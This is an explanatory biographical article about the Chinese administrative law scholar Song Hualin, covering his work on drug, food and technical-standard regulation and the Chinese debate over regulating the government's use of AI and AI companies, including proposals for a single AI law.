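# Song Hualin: from drug and food regulation to the regulation of artificial intelligence in China

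## Who is Song Hualin, and what posts has he held?

Song Hualin (宋华琳, born 1977) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law and the dean of the law school at Nankai University in Tianjin. He built his career on drug and food law, won prizes for a book on drug regulation, and later began studying algorithms and artificial intelligence. The law school's English profile, *Song Hualin* (Nankai University, 2016), lists his research areas as administrative law, government regulation, medical and health law, and network information law.

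People who follow AI policy are likely to come across Song's name because of how China regulates AI. China has no single AI statute. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan writes in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that Chinese regulators have instead introduced quick, targeted measures whenever a particular application began to cause public concern. Government agencies write and enforce most of these measures, so disputes about them tend to involve everyday questions of administrative law, such as what an agency may do, what procedure it must follow, and who can object. Song has also held posts closer to AI, as head of a Nankai centre for network and information law and as a researcher at an institute for China's AI strategy.

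### Administrative law, regulation and standards

Administrative law gives government bodies their powers, sets the procedures they must follow and lets people challenge what they do. In 2007, for example, after a run of drug-safety accidents, China's regulators began stationing inspectors inside pharmaceutical factories. Tang (2015), a former deputy head of Shanghai's food and drug regulator, wrote in *药品安全* ("Drug Safety") that the scheme lacked a legal basis and that nobody had shown it to be necessary. He also doubted that the inspectors had the knowledge or energy to oversee production, and he knew of no published evaluation of the results. An administrative lawyer would start with the missing legal basis, because an agency needs the legal power to carry out an inspection, however useful the inspection may be.

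A firm that loses its licence or is fined can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the regulator acted lawfully. Chinese courts can quash an agency's decision in a particular case, but they cannot strike down a ministry's rule.

Government regulation is public control of private activity through rules, licences, standards, inspection and penalties. Chinese writers use both 规制 and 监管 for it. Tang defines 监管 more narrowly, as the work of a relatively independent agency that uses its legal authority to set norms for firms and to control and supervise them. The subject overlaps with administrative law. An economist studying drug licensing might ask whether it makes medicines safer, while a lawyer in Song's field also asks which body may grant or withdraw a licence, on what evidence, and what an applicant can do about a refusal.

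Chinese legal rules are ranked, and a higher rule overrides a lower one. The national legislature or its standing committee passes statutes (法律), which rank below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations (行政法规), which rank below statutes. Ministries and other central agencies issue rules (规章) in their own fields, which rank below the State Council's regulations. Local legislatures and governments also make rules, which must comply with national statutes and State Council regulations. In drug law, the Drug Administration Law is a statute, the regulations for implementing it are State Council regulations, and the Measures for Drug Registration are an agency rule. Agencies also issue many notices and guidance documents (规范性文件), which officials follow in their daily work even though these documents are outside the formal ranking.

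A rule's rank affects the penalties it can impose. Where no statute or State Council regulation yet covers a matter, a ministry's rule may provide only for a warning, a notice of criticism or a fine up to a set ceiling. It cannot, on its own, take away a firm's licence. The Hong Kong law firm Haldanes (2024) writes that breaching the lower-ranking AI rules does not lead directly to criminal liability, though civil or administrative penalties may follow. The firm sees this as part of a pattern in which agencies first issue broadly worded rules for the most pressing problems, and what they learn may later go into a higher-ranking AI law.

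Technical standards fit awkwardly into this order because they are neither statutes nor regulations. They set measurable requirements for a product or process, such as the permitted level of a food additive, and specialists usually settle their contents. Once a statute requires firms to comply with a standard, a batch of medicine can be unlawful because it fails to meet a single figure in it. Tang therefore counts drug standards (national, local and those that firms set for themselves) among the legal and technical resources of drug regulation, alongside statutes. Such figures may well matter more to a factory manager day to day than anything in the Drug Administration Law.

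### From Zhejiang to the deanship

Song received his doctorate in constitutional and administrative law from Zhejiang University in 2006. He was also a visiting scholar at Yale Law School's centre for the study of Chinese law, but Nankai University does not say when. Nankai's English profile of him omits his first degrees, the year he joined the university and the years of his promotions, as do its later news items and admissions guides.

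The profile is dated 21 November 2016, but somebody at the law school must have revised it later, because it refers to the Vaccine Administration Law of 2019 and the State Council's cosmetics regulations of 2020. It still calls Song vice dean, so it is a reasonable guide to his position around 2020 or 2021 but out of date on his present one.

Song was probably a full professor by 2015. That year Tang cited two of his papers and thanked "Professor" Song Hualin of Nankai's law school in Tianjin for his help with the article on drug safety. People use courtesy titles in acknowledgements, so this is fair evidence of his rank, but it doesn't show when he reached it. Tang had helped run drug regulation in China's largest city, and he went to Song for help with an article on reforming it.

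The law school Song had joined was fairly young. Nankai opened a law department in 1980, turned it into a law school in 2004 and gained the right to award doctorates across the whole field of law in 2011, according to Nankai University's *学位授权点建设年度报告* (2022), an annual report on its degree programmes. The report lists the research areas of the school's administrative lawyers as basic theory, administrative acts and litigation, government regulation, the administrative law of medicine and health, and "credit governance", which means using records of trustworthiness to influence how firms and people behave. Song therefore shares his own subjects, regulation and health law, with his colleagues, though he may have shaped their interests or found that they already had them.

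The dated evidence of Song's time as vice dean comes from 2021. On 27 June he hosted a lecture by Zhang Zhiyuan, an administrative law professor from Shanghai, on how Chinese courts try cases against the government. Nankai University's *Professor Zhang Zhiyuan lectures on The new development of Administrative Trial System* (2021) calls Song associate dean. In November, Nankai University's *A Letter of Praise to Professor Song Hualin* (2021) calls him "Vice President of the Law School". Both titles, like "Vice Dean" in the profile, are most likely translations of the same Chinese title, 副院长.

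By June 2025 Song was dean of Nankai University's law school. He signed the school's welcome to applicants under that title in the university's undergraduate admissions guide, *南开大学2025年本科招生报考指南* (2025), and signed the same text as dean in the next year's guide, *南开大学2026年本科招生报考指南* (2026). He was therefore appointed between November 2021 and June 2025, though neither guide gives the date.

The school where Song is dean had 60 full-time teachers in 2026, 23 of them professors. Its courses have moved slightly towards his newer interests. Nankai University listed a course on AI and the rule of law worldwide among its recently added electives. The previous year's guide included data law among its examples, but not the AI course. It is not known whether Song was involved in the new course.

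### Learned societies and government advice

Song's profile includes a long list of outside posts. Nankai University calls him "Standing Director" of the China Health Law Society and of the Administrative Law Research Society, which is part of the Chinese Law Society, the official national association of legal scholars and practitioners. He is also "Director" of the Chinese Law Society's research society for network and information law. He is much more likely to be a council member of these three societies than the head of them. In Chinese learned societies, "director" normally translates 理事, a member of the council, and a "standing director" (常务理事) belongs to the smaller standing council that meets more often. No Chinese version of his own list was available to confirm this.

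It is also a common distinction. Nankai University uses 理事 in its Chinese admissions guide when it reports that its law teachers hold more than fifty posts of this kind in national societies. With 60 teachers, that comes to nearly one each, although some people will hold several. (At Nankai's own research centres "director" probably does mean the head.)

Two of his society posts are better evidence of his standing because they are leading positions in small groups of specialists. He has been vice president of a professional committee on government regulation and vice-chair of the health law society's academic committee. Nankai's law school hosted the administrative law society's annual meeting in 2020, around the time Song sat on the society's standing council.

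Song's work for government includes taking part in 13 expert consultations on making or revising laws and regulations, according to Nankai University. Several of these may have concerned the same law. Typically, the body drafting a law sends the text to a group of scholars or brings them together for a meeting, then collects their comments, which it is free to ignore. The university doesn't identify the consultations or report what Song said in them, so this evidence doesn't show whether he influenced any particular clause in a Chinese law.

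An invitation still had some value, judging by the state of drug regulation in the mid-2010s. Tang complained that regulators listened mainly to people inside the state and wrote many drug rules in private, without properly hearing companies or trade associations. He proposed procedures under which agencies would routinely bargain with industry and consult professional bodies. In some suitable areas, he would have let outside specialists decide, leaving the agency only supervision and a veto. In the system he described at the time, the agency still made the decisions, but an invited professor had better access than most of the firms that would have to obey the rules.

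Song has also belonged to official "publicity groups" for the Drug Administration Law, the Vaccine Administration Law and the cosmetics regulations. Members of such groups explain new legislation once the text is final, typically to local officials and to companies that must comply. His membership suggests that the drug regulator trusted him to present the law accurately, but it is weak evidence that he helped write it. He may have helped, since an agency has good reason to choose lecturers who saw the drafts.

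In Tianjin he has been vice chairman of the city's Food Safety Expert Advisory Committee. Food safety work at the municipal level mainly involves applying national laws and standards to local factories, markets and restaurants. He has also sat on Nankai's biomedical ethics committee and served as chief expert of a nationally funded project on the law of major public health emergencies, which is a research post. Advising the state is close to a normal part of a senior law professor's job at Nankai. The university tells applicants that dozens of the law school's teachers advise ministries, the Tianjin party committee and government, or the city's high court and prosecutors. Song's posts stand out mainly because so many of them concern food, drugs and health.

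The largest claim in the profile is that "central leaders" approved several of his consulting reports. The Chinese term is probably 批示, a note that a senior official writes on a document. Such a note can order action or show little more than that the official has read the document. Nankai University does not identify the reports or the leaders, so readers cannot judge how significant the approval was.

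His advice on COVID-19 is better documented. In November 2021 Nankai University announced that the research department of the Chinese Law Society, a national body, had written to praise him for emergency research on controlling the epidemic in accordance with the law. The society had used his papers in the seventh and eighth issues of its own reports, one on promoting vaccination and the other on improving nucleic acid testing for the virus. The announcement mentions no health authority that changed a rule or practice because of them.

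## What did he argue about drugs, food and technical standards?

Nankai University lists three awards for Song's monograph on drug administration law. One was a national award for research in the humanities and social sciences, most likely the Ministry of Education's award for universities. The others were second prizes, one in the first Fang De Legal Research Award and one in a competition for younger legal scholars, which is named after Dong Biwu, an early president of China's Supreme People's Court. The book probably covers the administrative law of medicines as a whole, not only the statute known in English as the Drug Administration Law. The prizes show that other scholars thought well of the book, but the university does not summarise its argument.

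He has kept working on the subject. In March 2022 the National Publishing Foundation, a state fund that subsidises books, agreed to support his "Drug Regulation and Rule of Law Series", according to Nankai University Law School's *Professor Song Hualin Won the National Publishing Foundation Project in 2022* (2022). The applicant was Yilin, a publisher best known for translated books, so the series may include translations. Nankai University also credits Song with seven books that he wrote or translated, but does not name the translations.

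### Who may write local drug rules?

Song and Jia Shengzhen wrote *The Possibility of Local Legislation in Pharmaceutical Regulation Area* (2016) for the first issue of a journal on local legislation. They asked how much room national drug law leaves for provinces and cities to make their own rules. The Drug Administration Law applies throughout China, but local officials do much of the inspecting and fining.

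Song and Jia began with existing local rules, some of which spelled out national provisions in more detail or adapted them to local conditions. For instance, if national law requires pharmacies to store medicines properly, a province might add how often they must record the temperature. Other local rules conflicted with higher-ranking law, or were cases of what Song and Jia call 借法扩权, using legislation to expand one's own power. This is a familiar risk in Chinese lawmaking because the agency that will enforce a rule often writes the first draft, and can give itself new powers to grant approvals or impose penalties.

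Song and Jia still wanted local legislation to continue. They argued that national drug law had gaps, and that a province that filled one would gain experience that could later improve the national system. China's Legislation Law, which sets out who may make which kinds of law, limits the risk of such trials. A province may legislate first on most matters that national law does not yet cover, but any provision that conflicts with a later national law loses its force.

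They were right that national law was slow to change. The State Council's regulations for implementing the Drug Administration Law dated from 2002 and had received only minor amendments by the time the article appeared. Their first full revision took effect on 15 May 2026, four years after the government published a draft. The law firm Han Kun (2026) writes in *全面修订！《药品管理法实施条例》核心条款解读*, a commentary on the new text, that the revision brings together more than twenty years of regulatory practice and gives several important schemes a clear basis in State Council regulations. Some of those schemes had presumably been based on lower-ranking rules until then.

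Song and Jia then considered which local bodies should make the rules. A 2015 amendment to the Legislation Law had extended lawmaking power from a few dozen large cities to well over two hundred, but only for matters such as urban and rural construction and management, environmental protection and the protection of historical heritage. Drug regulation is not on that list. A city could try to bring it under "management", but Song and Jia thought that position hard to defend. They concluded that the provincial legislature or the provincial government should make one set of rules for the whole province.

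This conclusion also fits their worry about agencies expanding their own power, although their abstract does not make the connection. Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, and their rules are easier to check for conflicts with national law than those of several hundred cities. A wholesaler that supplies pharmacies across a province would also have only one set of local rules to follow. However, a province would have fewer separate trials to learn from.

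Song and Jia saw room for provincial rules in five areas:

- supporting the reform of the health care system
- responding to difficult problems of public concern
- updating officials' ideas about regulation
- introducing new methods of regulation
- keeping administrative power within bounds

The last of these is the most interesting, because Song and Jia had just warned that officials use local legislation to gain power. A province could, for example, publish a scale of fines that leaves inspectors less discretion. But if the drug agency drafts the scale, it has little reason to limit its own discretion. Their call for better local legislation is sensible, but it does not settle who should draft it.

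National law now covers some of these matters. The Drug Administration Law as revised in 2019 has a separate chapter on the marketing authorisation holder, the company or institution that holds the approval for a medicine and is responsible for it from development to use. China had first tried this arrangement in ten provinces and cities, much as Song and Jia would have wanted, except that the national legislature had authorised the trial in advance. Their argument about cities has held up reasonably well. When the national legislature amended the Legislation Law again in 2023, it added "grassroots governance" to the list of subjects on which cities may legislate, which gives them slightly more scope, but it did not add drugs.

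### Sharing the work with industry

The 2019 law also requires drug regulation to follow the principles of risk management, whole-process control and "social co-governance" (社会共治). The last is close to what Chinese scholars call cooperative governance, in which firms, industry associations and other private bodies share regulatory tasks with the state. Tang had argued for it in the 2015 article he wrote with Song's help.

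Tang complained that regulators shut industry out of rule-making. He also thought that the law lagged behind practice, that the government kept reorganising its drug agencies, and that nobody had an overall plan for allocating technical resources. He wanted risk regulation, under which the state acts on possible harm before it happens.

Song's help does not mean he held these views, since scholars often help with articles they disagree with. His article with Jia called for new ideas and methods in drug regulation, which could include cooperation with industry but need not. The general principle in the 2019 law gives trade associations no particular task and does not establish what should happen when an association protects its members at the public's expense.

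### Who writes China's food standards?

Song's study of China's food safety standards and the law governing them won first prize at a national forum on food safety law in 2011. Nankai University names the study and the prize but does not say what Song thought was wrong with the system. The system is well documented, and it had changed a great deal shortly before he won.

Until 2009 several departments wrote food standards. Shi, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2007), in *Comparative Study of Food Safety Legal System of Standards*, listed the authorities for standardisation, health, agriculture and the environment. Two of the four authors worked in Beijing's food safety office. The paper found that standards often conflicted, so a producer could meet one department's limit and break another's. It was also unclear, according to the paper, what kind of legal instrument a mandatory standard was, where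 its force came from and how it ranked against other rules.

Part of the confusion came from the word "standard". Under World Trade Organization rules, a standard is voluntary and a mandatory requirement is a "technical regulation", but China used "standard" for both. Shi and colleagues proposed turning the mandatory food standards into technical regulations and increasingly leaving other standards to companies.

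China's legislature chose a different solution. The Food Safety Law, in force from June 2009, kept mandatory food safety standards but made the Ministry of Health responsible for writing and publishing the national ones. The national standardisation authority, which had once competed with the ministry to write standards, now only supplied their serial numbers. The ministry set out the procedure in its *Administrative Measures for National Food Safety Standards* (2010). Standards had to be based on the results of risk assessment, a scientific estimate of how likely a substance is to harm people and how badly. A review committee, with specialist subcommittees and a secretariat, examined the drafts and advised the ministry.

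With one ministry in charge, conflicts between national standards should become rarer. But the ministry also set up the committee that reviewed its drafts, so the quality of the review depended heavily on whom it appointed and how openly they worked, though the measures did require openness and transparency. The new procedure also left unresolved the older question of what a mandatory standard is in law. Lu (2026) still finds problems with the legal clarity, coordination and practical effectiveness of China's food standards.

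### Is a technical standard law?

Suppose a food standard allows half a gram of a preservative in each kilogram of jam, and a laboratory finds slightly more in a sample. The agency fines the producer, who goes to court. The producer may argue that the laboratory made a mistake, which is an ordinary dispute about evidence. But if the producer argues that the limit itself makes no sense, the judge has to decide whether the limit is law, which a judge will normally apply, or only expert opinion, which the judge can weigh against other expert opinion.

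Song's best-documented contribution to this problem is his general view that administrative rules bind, in practice, both the agencies that make them and the people those agencies deal with. Guo and Wei (2026), two scholars of public administration at Lanzhou University, cite a 2006 work of his for this view. It fits technical standards well. An inspector who finds too much preservative in jam will not normally re-examine the science behind the limit, and a jam maker will keep below the limit whatever its legal status.

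Song was describing what happens in practice. Chinese scholars still disagree about whether courts should treat standards as law. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard*, hold that even a mandatory standard is not law, because it contains technical requirements rather than rights and duties. In their view, firms must follow the standard only because a statute requires it, and they think courts make mistakes when they forget this.

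Sun (2024), in *The Legal Logic and Realization of Technical Standards*, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. Sun argues that standards are a technical kind of legal norm because public bodies make them under legal authority and by a set procedure, and statutes then refer to them. Sun also points out that agencies rely on them heavily in enforcement and that courts cite and examine them in judgments.

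Both sides accept that a standard gets its force from the law that refers to it, but they disagree about whether the reference turns the standard itself into law. Chen Wei (2022), in *作为规范的技术标准及其与法律的关系* ("Technical Standards as Norms and Their Relation to Law"), agrees with Chen and Liu that it does not, but gives a more practical account of why courts should usually follow standards anyway. Judges and inspectors cannot investigate from scratch whether every jar of jam is safe, but with reasonable effort they can check whether the preservative is above the limit set by a standard. Chen Wei therefore argues that they should follow the standard in most cases, but use a better way of establishing the facts if one is available in a particular case.

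This is probably the most useful of the three positions for a judge, since it gives a reason for deference and a condition for ending it. But it is harder on the producer than it seems, because the producer has to find a better test of safety than the one the ministry's specialists chose, and pay for the evidence. Tang and Wu (2026), in *Feasible Connection between National Standards and Novel Laws*, also try to set aside the question of whether a standard counts as law. Either way, they would let standards fill gaps in new areas of law where a legal provision needs a definition or a method.

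### How closely should courts look?

Chinese courts cannot hear a lawsuit directly challenging a guidance document, but they may examine one while deciding a case about a fine or another decision based on it. The Supreme People's Court began to develop this power through its own interpretations in 2000, and the legislature wrote it into the Administrative Litigation Law in 2014. A court that finds the document unlawful can refuse to rely on it in that case, though the document stays in force elsewhere. The argument about the legal nature of technical standards therefore matters in practice, because whether a producer can challenge a standard this way depends partly on whether the court regards it as a guidance document.

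Courts have used this power timidly. Yu and Zhang (2016), in *行政规范性文件司法审查权的实效性考察* ("How Effective Is Judicial Review of Administrative Documents?"), studied 14 cases from the Supreme People's Court's official gazette and found that this kind of review worked badly. They blamed the courts' strict hierarchy and their role in carrying out state policy, which give judges little incentive to challenge an agency. Doubts about the power's legal basis made judges even more cautious. The 2014 amendment removed those doubts but did not change the incentives. The sample is small, and the court chooses which cases its gazette publishes, but He Haibo (2021), in *论法院对规范性文件的附带审查* ("On Incidental Review of Normative Documents by Courts"), also reports poor results several years after the amendment.

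He Haibo wants judges to examine the relevant document even if the plaintiff has not asked. He wants them to check strictly whether the agency had the power to issue it, but to object to its procedure only for serious violations and to its content only where it is obviously improper. If courts reviewed the preservative limit this way, the jam producer would have a fair chance of showing that the wrong body had set it, but would be unlikely to show that the figure was too low.

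Song's own view of how closely courts should review technical standards is not documented, but he later wrote about a similar problem in American law. Song and Zhao (2024), in *Rulemaking Process of Policy Statement in America's Administrative Law and Enlightenment*, studied the policy statements in which US agencies announce how they intend to use their powers. These statements have no binding legal force, yet people may feel bound by them, which is close to the point Song made in 2006. US law exempts them from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. Song and Zhao write that, in practice, agencies may still draft a statement, review it internally, take public comments, publish it and later evaluate it. They describe a long effort to balance efficiency against democratic values, in which the procedure at times became too formal.

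Song and Zhao recommend that China learn from this when it makes its own guidance documents. They say agencies should follow a regular but flexible procedure and evaluate each document before and after issuing it, to restrain themselves. Since Chinese judges seldom challenge such documents, it makes sense to try to catch mistakes while an agency is still drafting. But as Song and Zhao note, US courts can also review important steps in the procedure, including an agency's refusal of a petition from the public. A Chinese agency that skipped the consultation would run less risk of a court ruling against it.

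## How did he come to write about AI, and what does he propose?

Little is documented about Song's move into AI apart from his two AI-related posts. Searches under his name found no interview or preface in which he explains the move, and no article of his on AI, although he has probably published at least two. It is therefore unclear which regulator, legal tool or procedure he favours, how he weighs safety against innovation, or whether he has a view on the risks of more advanced AI.

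### His two AI posts

Song directs, or has directed, the law school's Network and Information Law Research Center. In China this field covers data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms and algorithms. AI fits within it, but such a centre could also work mainly on privacy and do little on AI. Nankai University does not describe the centre's work or say when he became director. He has also headed the university's research centre for medical and health law, so he seems to have added the new field to his earlier one.

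His other post is "special researcher" at the China New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategy Research Institute. The title probably translates 特约研究员, an outside expert whom an institute invites to contribute but doesn't employ full-time. The institute is based at Nankai and has been led by Gong Ke, an engineer and former president of the university. It is best known for a series of reports on China's AI industry. It studies industrial strategy much more than law, and Song's post there doesn't show that he advised it on any particular rule.

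The institute is named after the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017. The plan is best known for its goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, but it also called for a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025, which gave Chinese law schools a good reason to study the subject. Hu Minjie (2019), in an article on the legal control of automated administration, *自动化行政的法律控制*, named Nankai among the universities that had begun to set up AI laboratories or centres for AI's legal problems. Hu did not say which kind Nankai had, so it is unclear whether Hu meant Song's centre.

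Song must have joined the institute after the plan appeared, and probably by about 2021, when the university seems to have last revised his profile. The year he took over the law school's centre is harder to narrow down, because the first version of the profile dates from 2016 and may already have listed that post. Nankai University also credits him with hundreds of press interviews. It doesn't give their subjects, but some may well concern AI.

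Two titles suggest what Song has written about AI, though neither attribution is confirmed. He is thought to have written one article with Meng Limian in about 2018, on the use of AI in public administration and how the law should control it. The other title is 法治框架中人工智能监管的制度建构, roughly "Building institutions for AI regulation within the rule of law". If both are his, he has worked on two separate problems: how to control the government's own use of AI, and how the government should regulate companies that make or sell it. Other Chinese scholars have written on both, and their work suggests what choices he would face.

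### Controlling the government's own AI

Suppose a city's environmental bureau connects sensors on factory chimneys to software that detects excess emissions, works out a fine and issues the decision. The bureau can watch every factory at all hours and treat similar cases alike. But the factory owner may first hear of the case when the fine arrives, with no official to talk to and no way to learn how the software reached its result.

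How much this matters depends on what the software decides. Hu cites a scheme by another administrative lawyer, Ma Yanxin, with four levels of automation:

- software that assists an official
- software that handles part of a procedure
- full automation where the law leaves no discretion
- full automation where discretion remains

A program that calculates a fixed fee is at the third level, and people can check its arithmetic. A program that chooses a fine between 100,000 and one million yuan is at the fourth level and has to weigh how serious the breach was and whether the owner tried to correct it. Mistakes in that judgment are much harder to show.

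Zhang Qingbo, a law professor in Wuhan, makes the most detailed proposals in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), on the legal risks of digital tools in government regulation. He accepts that such tools make regulation more efficient, precise and consistent, and less open to an official's bias or mood. He describes risks from the information that agencies collect and share, from procedures that leave people out, and from the algorithms themselves.

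He would apply the principle of proportionality to information, under which an agency may collect only what it needs for a legitimate purpose and must not do more harm than that purpose justifies. An agency that shares data with another would also have to respect the purpose it originally collected them for. In the factory example, the bureau could use the chimney readings to enforce emission limits but could not simply give them to the tax office to estimate the factory's output.

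He wants agencies to build procedural safeguards into the software. The system would have to notify people of their rights and pause at set points for their response, so that they keep the rights to be notified, to state their case, to defend themselves and, where the law provides for one, to have a hearing. This is practical because a system that cannot issue a fine until the owner has had a chance to reply is more reliable than an instruction that busy officials may forget. But the pauses would reduce the speed that the agency bought the system for.

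Zhang Qingbo proposes limits on what algorithms may decide alone and a right to refuse a fully automated decision. He would use audits, tests and human checks to keep algorithms accurate, assessments before and after use to find discrimination, and disclosure, explanations and audit records to make them less opaque. An audit might reveal that the software fines small factories more heavily than large ones, which no single owner could discover, while an explanation helps an owner contest a particular fine. Human checks are probably the weakest of these measures, since an official who has to approve several hundred decisions a day will tend to approve them all.

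Chinese law already contains some of this. The Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, requires agencies to review automatic monitoring equipment legally and technically before they rely on it, and to publish its location. They must also check that its records are true, clear, complete and accurate before using them as evidence. The Personal Information Protection Law of the same year lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them, and refuse one that software made alone. It covers state bodies as well as companies, but it protects only individuals, so a company could not use it to contest a fine on its factory. Zhang Qingbo's proposals would matter most in such cases, and at Ma's fourth level, where the existing rules on evidence don't help much with the choice of penalty.

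### Regulating AI companies

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls China's reliance on targeted measures a "small-incision" approach. China also uses general legislation and technical standards. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and include a requirement to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Rules on deep synthesis, which includes deepfakes, followed in January 2023, and interim measures on generative AI in August 2023. The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content according to a mandatory national standard.

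The list is still growing, and now includes a national rule on services that imitate human interaction. The rule affects AI companions, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes as chatbots designed for personalised and emotionally intense conversation. There is much less statute law on AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI, but it gives companies few precise duties. It mostly commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring.

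Regulators also develop rules through trials. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that local experiments with autonomous driving and AI in finance later led to national standards. Meanwhile, data controls and public safety measures limited the risks. Trials work better for driverless taxis, which a city can confine to certain streets and stop if they crash too often, than for chatbots, which people anywhere in the country can use on the day of their release.

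These rules do little about the problem in the first of Song's two titles. A program that a government bureau uses internally to draft penalty decisions is not normally a service to the public, so the generative AI measures would not cover it. A ministry's rule is also poorly suited to controlling how other ministries, the police or the courts use AI. Anyone who wants the same safeguards across government therefore has a fairly strong reason to want a statute, whatever they think about regulating companies.

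### One AI law or many rules?

Chinese scholars have argued for years about whether to replace or supplement the separate rules with a single AI law, and several have written drafts. Zhang and Yang worked with colleagues from other institutions on one, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, which sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse of AI. It would allow companies to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and would protect content that people create with AI's help. The AGORA database of AI legislation lists it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), dates the text to March 2024 and describes its special attention to "critical AI". The draft has no official force. Academic experts also wrote a second draft, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law.

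The draft by Zhang, Yang and their colleagues shows what a statute could add. China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for the national legislature, so an agency can require a chatbot provider to file its algorithm but cannot rewrite the law on who pays when the chatbot harms someone. Sun and Yusufu (2026), in *Global Legislative Developments in AI Governance*, list liability among the main difficulties AI raises, along with data security and biased algorithms. The case for a statute is strongest on matters such as liability, and weaker on labels or recommendation feeds, where agencies have already acted.

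In 2024 a Beijing university journal published a symposium on AI legislation, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024). The editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster legislation, but that the law's aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute. Yang and Zhang had helped write one of the drafts, so the symposium was not a random sample of Chinese legal opinion. Its opening contribution argues that safety and development support each other and that the law should give them equal weight. Few people would disagree, but this principle doesn't help a regulator decide whether to delay a useful product for another three months of tests.

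Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, tries to get past this difficulty in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, which argues for a dedicated AI law built around trust. Wang thinks debates about AI law have become stuck on the balance between efficiency, safety and innovation. Critics of the European Union's AI Act say its strict risk categories make it harder for small firms to enter the market, while critics of the looser American approach point to misuse of data and discrimination by algorithms. China's own provisions are scattered across many laws and have no common purpose, so some matters go unregulated while others are regulated by several agencies at once.

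Wang Yi would make trust the purpose of the law, arguing that people will use AI and companies will invest in it if the law makes clear who has which duties and how to obtain a remedy. The law would regulate AI by category and level of risk, adapt its requirements to the setting, and give several kinds of bodies a part in governance. It would also contain detailed provisions to make algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance itself trustworthy. The argument about gaps and duplication is persuasive, and a single statute could at least assign responsibilities. The argument about trust is weaker, because the legislature would still have to choose whose trust to favour. Three more months of tests, for example, may increase the public's trust in a product but reduce investors' trust in the regulator.

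Others favour a slower approach or a different starting point. In *Southern People Weekly*'s *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu favours legislating in small, quick steps and points out that the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible. *中國人工智能立法*, a commentary in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2026), is mainly about how to write an AI law. It objects to laws that start from a list of risks, because they treat AI as one thing and ignore differences between stages of development, capabilities and uses. It attributes many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system has the power to do and the intelligence that guides it, and proposes that the law match both to the task.

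The government has moved towards legislation but has not committed itself to a particular text. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) reports that they call for better laws, regulations and policies on AI. In an article in the newspaper *Legal Daily* that December, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser and vice president of the China University of Political Science and Law, urged lawmakers to press ahead. The article revived the debate, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). By June 2026, according to the commentary in *Twenty-First Century*, China had made clear that it would step up research on AI legislation and then draft a law.

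Song's position in this debate is unknown. The second of the two titles attributed to him refers to the rule of law, but supporters of a single statute and supporters of separate rules both use that phrase.
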